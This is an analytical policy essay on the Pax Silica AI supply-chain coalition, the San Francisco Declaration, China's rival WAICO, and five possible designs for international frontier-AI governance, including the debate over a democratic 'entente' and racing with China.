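Pax Silica binds its members to almost nothing. According to Tao, the Commission confirmed that the declaration is a political statement with no legal force. The clause on access has the firmest wording, since it is the only one that says what the signatories "will" do, but they promise only to try.

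Pax Silica's commitments are also imprecise. The word "respective" in the clause on sensitive technologies means each government enforces its own policy. The Netherlands could sign without restricting ASML's maintenance work in China, because Dutch policy allows it.

Nobody has delegated authority to interpret the text or hear a complaint. The State Department convenes the summits and announces who has joined.

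Pax Silica could still work without legal obligations, since CoCom had no treaty either. But it lacks the common list and weekly meetings that CoCom's members could use to try to stop another member's sale.

Members may have made firmer promises in separate deals with Washington. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a "hub-and-spoke model" of one declaration and many bilateral agreements, which lets the United States ask each partner for what that partner does best. At the June summit, Helberg singled out one such deal, the AI Acceleration Partnership with the UAE (The National, 2026). This flexibility suits countries that have little in common. However, Japan has no standing to complain if the UAE breaks a promise it made only to Washington. Separate deals also encourage the haggling over individual shares that Nordhaus wanted clubs to avoid.

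### What the San Francisco Declaration added

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department said the declaration turned shared principles into a working partnership with "a common baseline". Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes two categories of assets that the signatories want to protect.

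Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or transfer to a hostile actor could bring significant military or intelligence advantages, create undue economic leverage, or endanger national or economic security. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

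These definitions make the San Francisco text more precise than the founding declaration, but they describe kinds of harm and name no specific goods. Japan and the United States could accept every word and still disagree about whether servicing an older etching machine gives China a "significant" advantage. Wassenaar's members have had the same trouble deciding which transfers are "destabilising" for thirty years.

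The commitment made in San Francisco is slightly stronger than the one in the founding declaration, where the signatories only acknowledged that cooperation on enforcement was important. In San Francisco they called for stronger enforcement of their national policies. They also affirmed that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", which sounds like a military alliance. But Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the text creates no trade bans, tariffs or treaty-like duties, and that any measures depend on later decisions.

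The nearest thing to delegation is a proposal for five working groups. They would cover:

- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of advanced AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs
- security and resilience

The security group could draft a common control list if its members wanted one. The innovation group might work against shared safety rules, depending on who runs it. As described so far, all five groups would coordinate national policies but could not overrule them.

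Even so, regular meetings would help. If American, Japanese and Korean officials met every month, they could at least agree to start new controls on the same date, which would give Chinese factories less time to stock up.

### What a member may still do

Neither declaration contains a common control list, a rule against members undercutting each other, penalties, safety duties or a guarantee of access. South Korean firms could therefore take Micron's former customers in China without breaching either declaration. The United States could approve more sales of H200 chips without telling Japan first, and any member could let its companies release untested frontier models.

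Membership does not guarantee access to American chips or AI models. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on the same day that the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on sending advanced chips there. Britain and India also signed, five months after Washington had cut off their access to Anthropic's newest models. The signatories stressed "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but no clause would prevent another cut-off.

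On safety, Washington has asked its partners to favor lighter regulation. In June, 35 governments signed an AI Opportunity Statement, which Japan's foreign ministry published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, and said they aimed to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". This statement is no more binding than the other two, and it mentions "secure and trusted" AI, so a signatory could still pass a law requiring developers to test their models. But an American official could cite the statement when objecting to such a law.

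The G7 did little to fill the gap. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the G7's leaders didn't mention the Hiroshima Process in their texts this year, although they did discuss sharing information about AI incidents.

### Money promised and money committed

In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the announcement was not an appropriation, and public records did not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full $250 million would be small beside the costs of denial, since compensating ASML for the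 profit on $9 billion of lost sales would take nearly twenty times as much.

The department has taken a more definite step on cargo inspection. On 12 August it gave applicants eight days to propose a system, starting in Panama, that would compare cargo manifests with customs declarations and shipping records. If it worked, the system could expose mismatches like the one between Malaysian and Chinese figures for server trade. Awards were to be up to $50 million, but the official listing put the programme's total funding at $0, which may be an error. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm a winner.

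Pax Silica may burden some members in other ways. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that the Philippines plans to host a technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, and that tens of thousands of people have protested against it. A government that has to justify giving land and electricity to a foreign-led project will want something more definite than a shared vision in return.

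### No EU signature in November

The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission did not sign.

Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries thought the definitions were vague, disliked the American term "superintelligence", and feared for their freedom to regulate. The term matters because EU law regulates "general-purpose AI models", and a second term could make it unclear which systems a promise covers.

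The Europeans' signatures may be missing because only the founding members were invited to sign. Helberg held the signing at a "Founders Retreat", and the ten signatories are exactly the ten governments that had joined by February. None of the fifteen later entrants signed, including several in Latin America. But European governments had evidently seen a draft and objected to it, so the invitations are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

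The signatories include only three of the five governments that a denial regime needs. The Netherlands, which makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, is not currently a signatory, even though the declaration is about protecting sensitive technologies. The European complaint about definitions also seems fair, because a government can't judge how burdensome a commitment is until it knows which goods are covered. But Pax Silica grew to 25 parties in eight months with a text that required almost nothing of its signatories, and a precise list of controlled goods would probably drive some of them away.

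### The letter about choosing sides

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 governments that signed the June statement. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." According to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026), partners that also joined China's AI framework would lose their place in the American coalition, although the draft did not name China. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether officials would change it first. The State Department declined to comment.

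Pax Silica's members have never agreed to an exclusivity rule, which would be the strictest condition of membership. The founding declaration refers to reducing "excessive dependencies", which is a much weaker aim than forbidding a second partnership.

Kazakhstan prompted the letter. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June, and on 16 July it became one of 29 founders of the China-backed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). No other country is known to belong to both. *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) reported that the Kazakh political scientist Zamir Karazhanov thought his country was unlikely to give up AI cooperation with China, though he said much would depend on how far Washington went. In late October, RUSI still counted Kazakhstan as a member of both. In November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security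 Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026), a commentary in The Astana Times, still treated the two partnerships as compatible.

Expulsion would be a weak punishment, since Kazakhstan would lose few definite benefits and Washington would lose a partner with minerals it wants. Withholding American chip licences would be a much stronger one. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers use Nvidia's H200, and RUSI reports that the country had to wait for an American licence to launch the first. Kazakhstan now plans a $10 billion data centre with 100,000 AI processors. Washington could threaten that project whether or not Pax Silica existed.

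Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, told Axios in July that trusted partners should help shape controls on AI so that everyone applies similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". European trade ministers made nearly the same complaint about the MATCH Act.

### What China offers instead

China presents WAICO, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai, as a way to cooperate on AI governance and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. WAICO is a more formal body than Pax Silica because it has a founding agreement and will have permanent offices, but its members have not necessarily accepted more demanding rules.

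China's more practical offer is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. President Xi has promoted them to countries that can't afford or easily access the leading American models. Indian companies were already considering such models as a fallback that Washington couldn't cut off.

That advantage may not last. Haidar reports that Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to some of China's leading models. If it imposes them, countries would keep the versions they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind, and countries could not count on getting the next ones. They would also still need chips, probably American ones, to run the models. Open weights are also available from outside China. Kazakhstan's two flagship Kazakh-language models build on weights that the American company Meta published.

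Washington would have some difficulty asking its partners to avoid Chinese models. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) notes that officials have only recently been debating whether to restrict American companies' own use of them.

Chinese state media mainly object that Pax Silica is a closed club. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls it an "exclusive small circle" and argues that shutting China out will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive members' companies of a large market. Ding Chun, a Europe specialist at Fudan University, told Tao that membership could expose Europe to American extraterritorial control and pressure to buy American products.

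Neither declaration requires anyone to stop trading with China. The controls that hurt Chinese companies come from national laws, most of them older than Pax Silica. The point about lost markets is still sound, as ASML's lost sales in China show, and many Europeans share Ding's worry. China's appeal for open cooperation would be more persuasive if Beijing did not require licences for rare earths that factories in many signatory countries need.

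### Is democracy a condition of membership?

The UAE and Qatar have hereditary rulers, and both have signed both declarations. Kazakhstan has never replaced a president through an election. Helberg spoke of democratic innovation when India joined, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026), but Pax Silica's founding declaration doesn't mention democracy or human rights. The values the 35 governments named in June were "entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law".

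Democracy is therefore not a condition for membership. CEPA's *Pax Silica* finds the actual criteria unclear but notes that most founders control an important part of the supply chain. Japan has chemicals and optics, and Australia has minerals. The Gulf states can offer energy and capital for data centres.

There is a good argument for admitting these monarchies. As with India, leaving out a region with many data centres would open a way around denial controls. The usual worry that an autocracy's promises depend on who is in power may also matter less in monarchies where rulers seldom change.

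The argument is weaker if the goal is to keep the most powerful AI in democratic hands, as the Carnegie paper on a compute coalition proposes, because every large data centre in the Gulf puts some computing capacity outside democratic control. Gulf governments would also be awkward partners in writing rules on how states may use frontier AI to watch their own citizens. Pax Silica has no such rules, so it has avoided that dispute so far.

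## Which design would last longest?

Pax Silica grew quickly because it did not define what members must do or what they would lose by not doing it. A lasting regime would have to define both. Most proposals resemble one of five designs, which differ mainly in what a government gets in return for its concessions.

### Five designs

A supplier group would consist of the five governments that control chokepoints: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. They would keep a short common list of chips, memory and machines, start new controls on the same day and follow a no-undercut rule. In return, they would be exempt from American extraterritorial controls and share the cost of compensating the worst-hit firms. A member that broke the rules would lose its exemption. That loss would hurt because a foreign company that violates the American rules can lose its American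 software, customers and banks, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. Members would also have few firms to watch. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

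A consensus body would admit any government that accepted its aims, including India and perhaps China. Members would adopt control lists and safety principles unanimously, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and apply them through national law. Each member would receive information and help set the rules, but nobody could penalise a member for ignoring them.

An access club would give members chips and models in return for compliance. The compute coalition that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose is a partial example. The United States, its allies and other democracies such as India would form a loose network, with no formal organisation and no need to agree on every part of AI policy. Partners would contribute electricity, building sites and capital. They could get faster approval for data-centre investments in one another's countries, mutual recognition of safety tests, and preferential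 access to American chips on terms they had helped to negotiate. The proposal names no penalties, so a full club would have to add some. The obvious one is to stop supplying members that resell chips to China or leave their developers untested.

Belfield describes a closer version, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together and split the cost, much as they did with the F-35 fighter. American officials would still make the final decisions, and the computers would be in the United States.

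Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international organisation that would certify countries whose governments regulate civilian AI properly. Each government would still supervise its own firms. Under one possible standard, governments would license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

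In the stronger version, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law to get a certificate. Governments normally have to make a political effort to punish a rule-breaker, and each would rather leave that to the others. With the restrictions already in law, the punishment would be automatic, and a government would have to make an effort to stop it.

Belfield proposes an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that would tie certification to chips alone. A country without certified rules for frontier developers could not import large quantities of advanced chips. Only the five suppliers would have to enforce this, and chips go out of date too quickly for anyone to stockpile them for long. A registry could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. Later, inspectors could send a chip a coded challenge and time its reply,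 since a late reply would suggest somebody had moved the chip.

A middle-power coalition would leave out the United States. Canada, Britain, India, Japan and the EU could buy computing power together, build shared data centres and accept one another's safety tests. A member that broke the rules would lose its share of the computing power. France and the United Arab Emirates are already pursuing a joint data-centre project worth more than $30 billion. Coalition members would find it easier to share civilian rules than military ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across its sample, and that governments often don't publish the rules they use instead.

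### How the designs compare

These are rough judgements, since nobody has tried most of the designs on frontier AI.

| | Cost-sharing | Detecting breaches | Tolerance of different values | Protection if the leader withdraws | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier group | Possible, with few governments to negotiate | Good for machines, weaker for resold chips | Good, because members only need to agree on a list | Some, from allied chokepoints | Small, with no duties on developers |
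| Consensus body | Poor | Poor, because members report on themselves | Very good, but at the price of vague rules | Good, because members get little from the leader | Small |
| Access club | Good while the benefits last | Fair, if members allow audits | Fair | Poor, because the leader supplies the main benefit | Moderate, if access depends on testing |
| Certification scheme | Fair, with help for poorer regulators | Good, with inspections and a chip registry | Fair, because national rules can differ above a minimum | Uncertain, because one exit could cause others | Potentially large |
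| Middle-power coalition | Fair, but members must pay for everything themselves | Fair | Good | Very good | Limited, because most frontier developers are outside |

Certification scores best on safety because chip supplies would depend on how a country regulates its developers. But the United States, Japan and India would probably fail an inspection today, since their testing is voluntary. The suppliers could hardly refuse chips to India for lacking rules they don't have either, so certification would have to wait for Congress to legislate or start with a much weaker standard.

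Inspections would also create a risk of spying. Trager and colleagues would reduce this risk by keeping foreign inspectors away from the leading laboratories, but other countries would then have to trust American regulators to report honestly on American companies.

### If Washington suspends allied access

Suppose a new US administration stops allies from buying advanced chips and using the newest American models, and sets no end date.

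In a supplier group, the Netherlands would be the most likely to leave. It could make its point by refusing further limits on servicing and granting licences for older machines more freely, without selling China extreme ultraviolet machines. Japan and Taiwan would probably stay, because they depend on the United States for protection against China. Joint enforcement and new controls would fail, but most existing controls would remain, partly because American law would still apply to ASML and Samsung. If the suspension lasted, the allies could also use their chokepoints against American chip companies.

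No government would leave a consensus body, because membership would not guarantee access to anything. Other governments could complain about the United States at a meeting, but it could block any decision against itself.

An access club would be weakened most, because it would lose the benefit that kept its less committed members in. India would probably leave first, and France might follow. Australia, Britain and Japan would have reason to stay because of their alliances. Faster investment approvals and shared testing methods could continue among the others, since neither depends on American supplies.

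A notice period would reduce the disruption when a state withdraws. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice before a state leaves an agreement limiting AI development, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. Allies couldn't replace American models in four months, but they could switch their hospitals and power grids to weaker models.

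If the United States left a certification scheme, the scheme would lose its chip supplies but keep its control over imports. American companies would still want to sell in Europe, Japan and India, so if those markets accepted only products from certified countries, the companies would press Washington to stay. Washington might leave anyway, and Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of one key state might set off a cascade in which others dropped their trade restrictions too. National safety laws would survive because each country would have passed its own.

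A middle-power coalition would lose no members and might gain some, but its data centres would still need chips that American companies design. Belfield imagines allies combining Dutch and East Asian chip production with British and Canadian researchers and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Withholding those resources from the United States could make their project competitive. Belfield nevertheless considers it a second-best option, because the East Asian members rely on American military protection that Britain and France could hardly replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also doubt that a coalition without Washington would have the scale to compete with China.

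### If China offers India a lower price

Now suppose India has reliable access to American chips and models, but China offers its own for much less. China seems unlikely to offer many chips soon, because its own developers don't have enough. Cheap models are more plausible, though Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Chinese companies seem to be keeping more of their best models private.

A supplier group would lose no members, since India isn't one of the five. Any chips China sent to India would be unavailable for training Chinese models, so the deal might slightly help the group's aim. In the longer run, though, Huawei would gain revenue and experience. In a consensus body, India could accept the offer without breaking a rule.

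An access club would have a harder time keeping its members if China made them a rival offer. In the repeated game, a reliable club benefit was enough to keep a partner like India if δ, the weight it puts on the next round, was at least 0.75. If leaving the club brings a Chinese offer worth 2 in every later round, δ must be at least 0.90. If the offer is worth 3, India would leave at any value of δ. The club could match China's offer, but other members would soon ask for better terms too. It could also let India use Chinese models and stay. India would probably prefer that, since it would see a demand for exclusivity as a threat to its strategic autonomy. If India did leave, the club would lose a large supply of electricity and engineers, but its chip controls would hardly change.

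A certification scheme gives India the strongest reason to refuse Chinese models. Unless China was certified too, India would have to ban those models to keep its own certificate. If India lost its certificate, Indian software companies could lose customers in every certified country, so they would lobby hard to keep it. The scheme's weakness is that inspectors can't easily tell which model helped to write a program.

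India might also object to the scheme. Belfield expects critics to call a chip agreement unfair in the same way as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has never signed. India would have less reason to complain if inspectors held the United States to the same standard.

In a middle-power coalition, India could accept the Chinese offer and remain a member. Japan might refuse to let Chinese models handle shared government data, so some joint projects could fail. Joint safety testing would continue, and members would have more reason to pay for it if one of them used Chinese models widely.

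The consensus body would probably last longest, because it would require so little of its members. Among the designs that would change what governments do, the supplier group looks the most durable. It needs few members, and their alliances and American law would keep most of them in it. But it would do little for safety. Limiting safety cooperation to the group's members would exclude India for no good reason, since India can test models without promising to deny chips to China.

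### Would a democratic bloc make the race worse?

Four of the five designs would leave China out, at least at first. Critics object that a democratic bloc would intensify the race with China and exclude a state whose restraint everyone needs.

The objection became prominent in 2024, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for an "entente" of democracies. The entente would secure the chip supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips from adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its rivals were better off accepting the same bargain than competing. The MIT researcher Max Tegmark (2024) replied in *The Hopium Wars* that this was a "suicide race". He argued that China would race too, both sides would cut corners, and both would lose if either built an AI that nobody could control.

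A rough calculation shows where they disagree. Suppose a coalition that races has an 80 percent chance of winning. It values winning at 10, losing to China at −5, and losing control of AI at −100, whoever built the system. If the chance of losing control is *p*, racing is worth 7 − 107*p* on average. If both sides could stop, and stopping is worth 0, the coalition should prefer stopping whenever *p* is above about 6.5 percent.

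But if China continues alone at the same risk, stopping is worth −5 − 95*p* to the coalition, which is always worse than racing. This is the strongest case for an entente, but it depends on the race itself adding little danger. If China alone would create a 10 percent risk, and joining the race would raise that to more than about 20 percent, the coalition does better by staying out. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much danger a race adds.

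Under Tegmark's alternative, each country would first adopt binding safety standards in its own interest, as countries do for medicines and aircraft, and hold back systems it could not control. This step did not require trusting China. The United States and China could then harmonise their standards and press other countries to follow. The plan would fit well with shared safety rules among democracies and conflicts mainly with the part of the entente that called for scaling up quickly.

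The case for a bloc has since become more specific and somewhat more cautious. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. According to Semafor, Amodei argued in another essay in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want to shift the balance toward democracies without speeding up the whole AI buildout.

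By June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* was also calling for outside testing of powerful models. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) explains that, under this proposal, governments would be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research.

Critics also question the division between democracies and autocracies. The American magazine Current Affairs calls it simplistic and points to the United States' own use of force abroad. The US government gave critics another example when it cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models the day after Amodei published the June essay, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes.

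The most direct alternative includes China from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would run its executive council and check each other's compliance, and other states with leverage might join the council later. Allies such as Japan might then have to accept rules that Washington and Beijing had written.

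Such an agreement would also be hard to enforce. Finke considers a cap on training compute signed by China and the NATO members, and assumes that neither side could switch off the other's chips. A state that broke the agreement would then suffer mainly in reputation, which may not deter a state that could gain a decisive lead in AI.

### Does a lead leave time for caution?

Supporters of a bloc reply that a secure lead makes it easier to be cautious. Like Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Anthropic thinks a close race encourages companies to cut corners. It adds that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The argument is plausible but depends on several assumptions.

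One assumption is that democracies can get a large lead and keep it. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. Anthropic thinks 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028 if the United States and its allies close the gaps in chip controls and stop Chinese firms from copying American models. Washington recently loosened its controls by approving large sales of H200 chips, then tightened them by restricting rented compute. Theft can also erase a lead. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

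Another assumption is that the leaders would slow down. A company that paused for six months to test a model could lose customers to an American rival long before a Chinese one caught up. Only a rule that applied to every American developer would let them use the national lead for testing. Amodei's proposal to let governments block dangerous models would do this, but Congress has not passed such a law.

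The lead might also be too short. A seven-month lead allows at most seven months of delay before the rival catches up, if the rival keeps the same pace. That could be enough to fix a known jailbreak or finish a set of tests. Tegmark thought that learning to control AI as capable as people might take decades, and a two-year lead would not be long enough for that.

Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. By contrast, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the two countries have the most reason to agree to share power and benefits before they know who will win, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent to a 20 percent chance of everything. Once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share.

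Suppose the United States and China each value a share of the total at the square root of its size, so that the first part matters much more than the last. If each has an even chance of winning, each would accept any deal that gave it at least 25 percent, which leaves half of the total to bargain over. If the United States has a 95 percent chance, it would want at least 90 percent and China would settle for almost nothing, which leaves less than a tenth to bargain over. A large lead would get Washington better terms, as Anthropic expects, but also give it less reason to make a deal. Either way, China would need some assurance that the winner would keep its promise.

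Anthropic cites evidence that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. These findings are a reason not to want Chinese developers in the lead, but also a reason to want China under shared safety rules, because its developers often release models that anyone can download.

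Certification could offer China a way into the regime. Belfield doubts that China would join the inspection agency at first, but notes that under a chip agreement based on certification, suppliers could relax their controls if China proved that it met the safety standards. The present controls offer no such path. China would still have to admit inspectors, and the United States would have to sell chips to a rival that passed.
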